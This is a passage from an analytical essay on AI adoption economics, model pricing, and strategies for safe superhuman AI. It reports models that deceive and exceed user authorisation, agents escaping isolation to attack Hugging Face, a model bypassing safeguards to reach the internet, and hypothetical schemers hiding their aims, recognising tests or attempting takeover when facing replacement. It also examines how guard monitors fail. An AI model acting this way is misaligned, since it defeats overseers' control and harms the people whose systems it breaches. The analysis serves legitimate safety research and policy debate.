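Other surveys find much higher rates of use but similarly small effects. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. The Census figure presumably differs because the surveys used different questions and samples. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the past three years. Two thirds used AI regularly themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected AI to raise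 productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this pattern of widespread use with little reported effect, but the early years of a faster transition could look the same. Executives who see no effect on productivity may be right about the past three years but still misjudge the next three. The surveys do show that weaker AI is already in use, or easy to buy, in most of the places where a firm might later consider a humanlike system.

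### Where a person is still the alternative

Most firms that start using AI compare it with a person they might otherwise pay. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes a survey of small American businesses. In the survey, 26% of AI users had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid somebody off because of AI. Skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs. Frequent users estimated that using AI instead of paying for outside help saved them 16% of their revenue. Estimates like this are probably too high, because people rarely know what they would have spent otherwise.

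Firms skip hires more often than they dismiss people, so AI can change the alternative it is compared with without causing obvious mass redundancies. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners. Of those using AI, 84% said it had not changed their workforce, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. All the owners had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so the 86% who used AI are not typical of small businesses.

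The Goldman Sachs survey also gives some evidence about which tasks come first. In 2024, 74% of the AI users wrote marketing material with it and only 18% used it for financial analysis and business planning. By 2026, marketing had fallen to 65% and financial analysis and planning had risen to 42%. A dull advertisement does little harm and the owner can see the problem at once, while a mistake in a financial plan may cost a lot and stay hidden for months. Owners seem to have started with work that was easy to check and moved on as the models improved or as owners came to trust them.

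In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14% said they now earned money by fixing what AI had produced. Customers who want a person might value even a superhuman AI with no risk of mistakes less than an employee, because they are paying partly for the person.

### Astra, Sol and the next-best model

Firms that already use AI face a different choice, as OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show. The company sells models at several levels, including Astra, the most capable, and Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that this model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at programming, using a computer and professional work, for a fifth of the price per token (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives the standard prices and the cost of an invented task that uses 200,000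 tokens of input and 20,000 of output.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.03 |

All three are far cheaper than an employee who takes an hour over the same task, so a firm comparing them only with the employee would hardly care about the price differences among them. A firm that already uses Sol has to decide whether Astra is worth another $2.40 per task. If a failed task costs $50 to fix, Astra has to fail at least 4.8 percentage points less often than Sol to be worth it. If a failure costs $5,000, a difference of 0.05 points is enough. So customers will tend to use the strongest model first where mistakes are expensive, and a cheaper one for everything else.

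A better model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts, so the price per token doesn't quite measure what customers care about. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that buyers want to know the price per task. He is correct, though the argument also helps OpenAI sell an expensive model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a stronger version of Astra, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company cancelled the release in late September after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. OpenAI had designed it to handle complex work with less human help, which would have brought it closer to filling a person's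 role.

The fault seems to have come partly from that aim. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from acting without permission. An employer faces the same problem with a very determined employee, but an employee usually knows which rules matter. In the worked example's terms, OpenAI had increased both the value of the model's work and the chance of the large loss. Customers and OpenAI could do without the new model fairly easily because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were available. Cancelling it would have cost the company much more if its only other product had been useless.

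OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, only seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, while Sol's prices stayed the same. By OpenAI's figures, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. On a programming test, the new Sol came within half a point of the new Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task.

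OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for customers' hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, which implies that customers often don't need Astra, one of the strongest models on the market. IBTimes UK reports that many OpenAI employees try Sol first. Developers choose which tests to publish, so the two models may differ more in practice than the published results suggest.

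None of these models can fill a person's whole role, so we can't tell from them how a humanlike system would sell. But they suggest that its developer would have to compete with its own cheaper products, and that a small improvement in ability might not justify a price five times as high.

### If superhuman AI arrived suddenly

A superhuman system without useful predecessors would have no weaker rival of its own kind, but buyers would still compare it with LLMs. A human-level brainlike system would have to beat an LLM with a human checker, as the humanlike AI in the worked example had to. The lower standard of 80 would apply again only to tasks that LLMs can't do usefully, which may include running a company for years or doing a whole job that nobody can break into parts.

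The alternative matters much less if the new system is far above the human level. Suppose it produces work worth 500 at the same cost of 30 and with the same average loss of 10. Its net value is 460, which is 420 more than the employee's and 395 more than the weaker AI's, so a firm would buy it in either case. The comparison with weaker AI changes the decision mainly when the new system is only somewhat better than what firms already have, as nearly every new system is if AI improves gradually.

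A far more capable system might also do far more damage. If it had a 5% chance of causing a loss of 20,000, the average loss would be 1,000, and the system would be worth minus 530. The firm could still want it if other people would bear most of the loss.

A sudden arrival would also make the risk much harder for buyers to estimate, because there would be no record of how often earlier versions caused trouble. On a gradual path, buyers can check that record, and developers can withdraw a version that does worse, as OpenAI did. If a firm knew only that the chance of losing 200 was between 1% and 30%, the net value of the humanlike AI in the first table could be anywhere from 10 to 68, so it could be the best of the three options or by far the worst. The first buyers would probably be those most willing to gamble, or those who expected somebody else to pay for the mistakes.

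If Byrnes is right that developers would hardly use a brainlike AI before it became superintelligent, there might not be any buyers. A few engineers would decide whether to use it, or a government would if it found out in time, unless the system escaped their control first. Without buyers, the surveys and price lists would be of little help, because the relevant comparison would be with some other kind of AI that the developers could have built instead.

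## Which kind of AI is the better alternative to build

Developers and governments can influence which kinds of AI get built. People who worry about superhuman AI mostly want developers to do one of four things: copy human minds, build systems that answer questions but don't act, improve agents in small steps and correct their faults along the way, or hold off on superintelligence for now. The best choice depends on how superhuman AI arises. Correcting faults in small steps works only if weaker agents come first, and a ban on superintelligence is much easier to enforce if building it takes an enormous data centre.

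All four are meant to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. A Lawfare review of their book replies that this depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before anybody builds the first superhuman system.

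### Emulations with human motives

A brain emulation would start with a particular person's motives. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this makes it safer than AI that programmers design from scratch. Nobody would have to define fairness or compassion for a computer, because a copy of a compassionate person should already be compassionate. Psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies with the methods they use on people. Eth also expects a bad emulation to do less harm at first, since the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none of them had taken over. The brain's design is so messy that an emulation would probably struggle to improve itself quickly.

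The comparison with seven billion people is weaker than it looks. If an emulation runs a thousand times faster than a brain and its owner makes ten thousand copies, the copies together can do the work of ten million people who all want the same thing. No human dictator has had that many perfectly loyal followers. Emulations could also have human motives such as ambition and cruelty, so much depends on whom people choose to copy.

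In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warns that research on emulation may produce brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") AI instead, since researchers could learn enough about the brain to borrow its methods before they could copy a whole brain. He considers this the most dangerous of the three kinds because it would be as messy as a brain but wouldn't have a person's motives. He adds that even a working emulation might not be faithful. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation, he predicts that a cruder technology would first produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

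His other objection is that emulation only postpones the main danger. AI that isn't limited by the brain's design should eventually become more powerful than any emulation, so people would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then a second transition to superhuman AI. If superhuman AI comes first, they face only the transition to superhuman AI.

Eth answers that emulations would make the second transition safer. They could think about alignment much faster than we can, and an AI that learns values from human feedback could get far more feedback from emulations. He hopes people would choose unusually ethical and capable minds to copy. But he concedes that in Hanson's forecast the market selects emulations for profit, and that fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safeguards.

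To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if people build it without emulations. Suppose also that the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance of disaster, but that their safety work then lowers the risk from superhuman AI to 10%. The total risk with emulations first is 14.5%, so Eth would be right to prefer them. But if neuromorphic AI has a 40% risk, aiming for emulations becomes the worse plan once the chance of getting neuromorphic AI by accident exceeds about 22%.

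That chance depends on what researchers study. Eth says neuromorphic AI needs a better theory of how the brain works, while emulation needs more detail about it, and he favours tools such as tiny probes that would provide that detail. The chance is more worrying if Byrnes's account of the cortex is convincing, because Byrnes expects neuromorphic AI.

The strongest evidence in favour of emulation would be an emulated mouse that remembers what the original mouse learned, created while brain-inspired AI still works badly. This looks unlikely because emulation is so far behind other AI.

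### AI that explains but doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part of the system generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help scientists do research, developers check what AI agents are about to do, and AI researchers design even smarter systems more safely.

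A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. Suppose training rewards a system for correct forecasts about banks, and depositors read the forecasts. The system could learn that predicting a run on a bank tends to cause one, which makes the forecast correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the answer.

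To check an agent's action, the Scientist AI would average over its theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory)

For example, suppose the guard gives 90% probability to a theory on which the action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so a guard that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. If it used only the most probable theory, it would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the action.

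The main objection is that agents outcompete tools, because tools need a person to decide on every step. A good question-answering system is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have ordinary software carry out the answer, and repeat. The safety of a Scientist AI would then depend on who has access to it, and a company that refused to build this loop might lose customers to one that built it.

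The proposal is more realistic if the Scientist AI guards agents instead of replacing them, because a company could sell both together. But even a low rate of false alarms would interrupt many jobs. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, only 13% of jobs finish without an interruption. If the guard wrongly blocks 0.1%, 82% do. A company with impatient customers would be tempted to make the guard less strict. The guard also has to understand what the agent is doing, which is harder if the agent is much more capable than the guard.

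If AI improves gradually, developers can try a guard on each generation of agents and measure what it misses. If superhuman AI arrived suddenly, the guard would have to work the first time, on a kind of agent it had never been tested on. The most useful evidence for this approach would be a guard that reliably catches a stronger agent's harmful actions with few false alarms. The case for replacing agents altogether would be much stronger if a non-agentic system did research as well as the best agents.

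### Practising on weaker agents

The leading companies mostly build agents and correct the faults they find in each version before releasing the next. Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, defends this approach in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." The article reports that fewer people now think developers must get alignment right on the first try.

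This approach gives developers practice without making them give up the most useful products. But small steps aren't automatically safe. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%, hardly better than one large step with a 20% risk. The benefit comes from what developers learn between steps, so it depends on whether those lessons still apply to AI that could overpower everyone.

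Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment methods that work on weaker AIs probably won't work on superhuman ones. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, divides AI development into the period before an AI is able to kill everybody or resist correction and the period after. Researchers can safely test alignment methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

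In their example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could make him the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with a real army.

Researchers could test an AI by fooling it into thinking it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled is different from one that can recognise a real opportunity. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how those states change as a mind becomes superintelligent. Having several superintelligences police each other would also have to work the first time.

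They compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which predicted a huge range of cases very well but fails near the speed of light. A small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was one of the few early signs of a problem. A regulator who refused to approve a near-light-speed mission because of that discrepancy would have been right, even though the refusal would have seemed unreasonable.

Statistical safety testing has the same problem. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent safety tests, researchers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses, as long as the tests resemble those uses. No number of tests can give them this confidence about a situation unlike any they tested.

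### The gradualist reply

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by an alignment researcher, objects that the book draws too sharp a line between the periods before and after AI becomes dangerous. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, there may be no single day when that happens. People will also be using AI to defend against attacks and to study how to control later systems, so the defences will get stronger as AI does.

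The post's version of Bob's story has many Bobs. They start as interns, become managers, and perhaps one becomes mayor of a real town. If they secretly wanted power, every one of them would have to hide it perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. If a model has a 1% chance of giving itself away on each of 500 independent occasions, the chance that it never does is under 1%. The author therefore expects to see increasingly large failures long before one that could kill everyone. If disaster still happened, people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

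However, the occasions may not be independent. A model that has learned to recognise a test could pass all 500 for the same reason.

One commenter answered that smooth progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that kills the observer. Another, in the LessWrong thread under the post, pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Conditions can change in ways that don't matter, so a new environment doesn't by itself mean the risk is high. Both points seem logically right to me, which leaves the empirical question of how similar the two periods are.

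Another commenter illustrated the gap with two invented thresholds. Suppose AI can reliably hide its aims once it scores 180 on the Epoch index, and can seize control once it scores 210. At 15 points a year, researchers would spend two years working on models whose worst fault they couldn't detect. If AI research sped up threefold, they would have eight months. The models they had caught scheming might also be a poor guide to the rest, because schemers that get caught differ from those that don't.

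An AI might still reveal itself early if it expected its developers to replace it with a model that had different goals. It might then attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it would never get a better chance. The attempt would warn people, but it wouldn't happen if successive models shared the same goals and were willing to wait for each other.

The lessons are least likely to carry over if the method changes. According to *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, today's models can accumulate new knowledge only during training or within the limited text they are working on. A system without this restriction might come from a fresh training run with a better learning algorithm. Superhuman AI might need a completely different approach, according to the gradualist post, in which case it would be further away. But Byrnes could agree that it is years away and still expect the last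 stage to be too short for much practice.

Some lessons should still apply even then. Developers who have learned to isolate a model, record what it does and shut it down quickly can use those skills on any kind of AI, although a much more capable system might get around these safeguards. But methods that rely on reading an LLM's written reasoning would be useless for a system that doesn't write any.

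Developers could produce better evidence that practice works by predicting a new model's faults before they train it, then publishing how often they were right. The evidence would also be better if their methods for correcting faults worked better on larger models than on smaller ones. One critic in the thread asked for failure rates near zero on today's safety tests before anyone builds stronger models. Another worried that researchers would then push down the measured rates without fixing the underlying problem.

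### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence about whether warnings appear and whether developers act on them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security skills test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

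The gradualists can fairly count these incidents as the kind of failures they predicted. The incidents were serious, happened well before AI could overpower everybody, and gave researchers something to study. But the developers were slow to notice some of them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and the Anthropic incidents went back to April.

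OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and after the September incident it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The August pause evidently didn't prevent the September incident, although the causes may have been different. By mid-November OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders have little way to tell how thoroughly the company had fixed the underlying problems.

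Anthropic's later delay is a better sign in one respect, because no accident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. At the recent rate, the Epoch index rises by less than two points in six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

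So far, companies have responded to warnings with short, voluntary pauses. None of the systems involved could have taken over the world, so the incidents can't show how a system capable of that would behave. But developers sometimes lose control of agents they are actively testing, which weakens any plan that assumes careful supervision.

### Stopping before superintelligence

Some people think the incidents are reason enough to stop. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).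 Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the case for banning superintelligence is simple. Nobody can test alignment under the conditions that matter, and a failure would be permanent. People could still build superintelligence later if they learned how to do it safely, and weaker AI would provide many of the benefits in the meantime.

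In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without arguing for it. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined. That is a good question, because the worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and the answer would depend on the benefits and the risk.

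Whether waiting saves lives depends on how much people reduce the risk in the meantime, as an invented example shows. About eight billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose superintelligence built now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of research would cut this to 5%. Waiting would then save 400 million of today's people on average. The delay would lead to as many deaths only if superintelligence could have prevented two thirds of all deaths in those ten years. If the research cut the risk only to 9%, waiting would save 80 million people, and superintelligence would have to prevent only about 13% of deaths to save as many. These figures leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

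Gradualists think researchers learn most from the newest systems, which gives them a reason to expect less from a long wait. But a ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop anyone from studying existing systems. People can also oppose a ban and still worry about AI. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill denies claiming that everything will be fine if current AI trends continue. He wants to try many safety measures at once, and thinks relying on a ban comes closer to depending on a single measure.

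### Slowing down

Amodei proposes a slower pace instead. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the American government to have the authority to halt development of a model too powerful to contain. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much each model speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes research 10% faster than the last. If researchers have to keep using the previous model for the first 14 days, they lose about 2% of their output, or about 9% if they have to wait 60 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 12% and 50%. The rule would therefore hardly affect a laboratory whose AI gave it little help but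 would slow one close to runaway improvement, which is sensible for a speed limit.

OpenAI proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. It suggests perplexity as part of the measure. Perplexity is e raised to a model's average penalty for predicting the next piece of text, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Regulators could measure perplexity cheaply and track it over time.

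But perplexity is a much worse measure of danger. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had far more reinforcement learning and is a much better hacker. Perplexity also wouldn't apply to a brainlike system that doesn't predict text. OpenAI wants regulators to use other tests alongside it, and regulators would need those tests most if superhuman AI arrived through a new method.

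Critics think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the proposed ban: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals but doubts that audits and risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. Lawmakers may also be too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law.

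The companies that ask for limits have commercial interests too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows every laboratory equally would help the leader stay ahead. This is a reason to examine a proposal's details carefully, but a rule that benefits one company can also be good for everyone else.

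### What a ban could reach

Governments could enforce a ban on superhuman AI most easily if it grew out of today's LLMs. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count, and a few companies own most of them. Regulators would still have to decide where to set the limit, because steady progress provides no obvious line between a very good assistant and superintelligence. They would probably need to set it well below the level they feared.

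If Byrnes is right that ten H100s would be enough, inspecting large data centres wouldn't prevent a small group from training a superintelligence. Governments would have to restrict research on particular algorithms, which is far more intrusive and would be hard to enforce worldwide. A ban would therefore be more valuable in his scenario, because there would be little chance to practise on weaker AI first, but it would also be much less likely to work.

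A temporary halt could even make the arrival of superhuman AI more sudden. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the same budget would buy 7.6 times as much after five years, and researchers might also have found better algorithms. The first laboratory to resume could then skip several of the intermediate systems it would otherwise have built and tested. Regulators could reduce this danger by limiting how much computing power each new model may use after the halt, so that developers still had to build the weaker systems first.

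The case for a halt would be much stronger if a model turned out to have hidden its aims through years of testing, or if incidents kept getting worse after developers tried to fix the causes. It would be weaker if several generations of increasingly capable agents worked with wide access to real systems and outside investigators found fewer and less serious faults in each new one.
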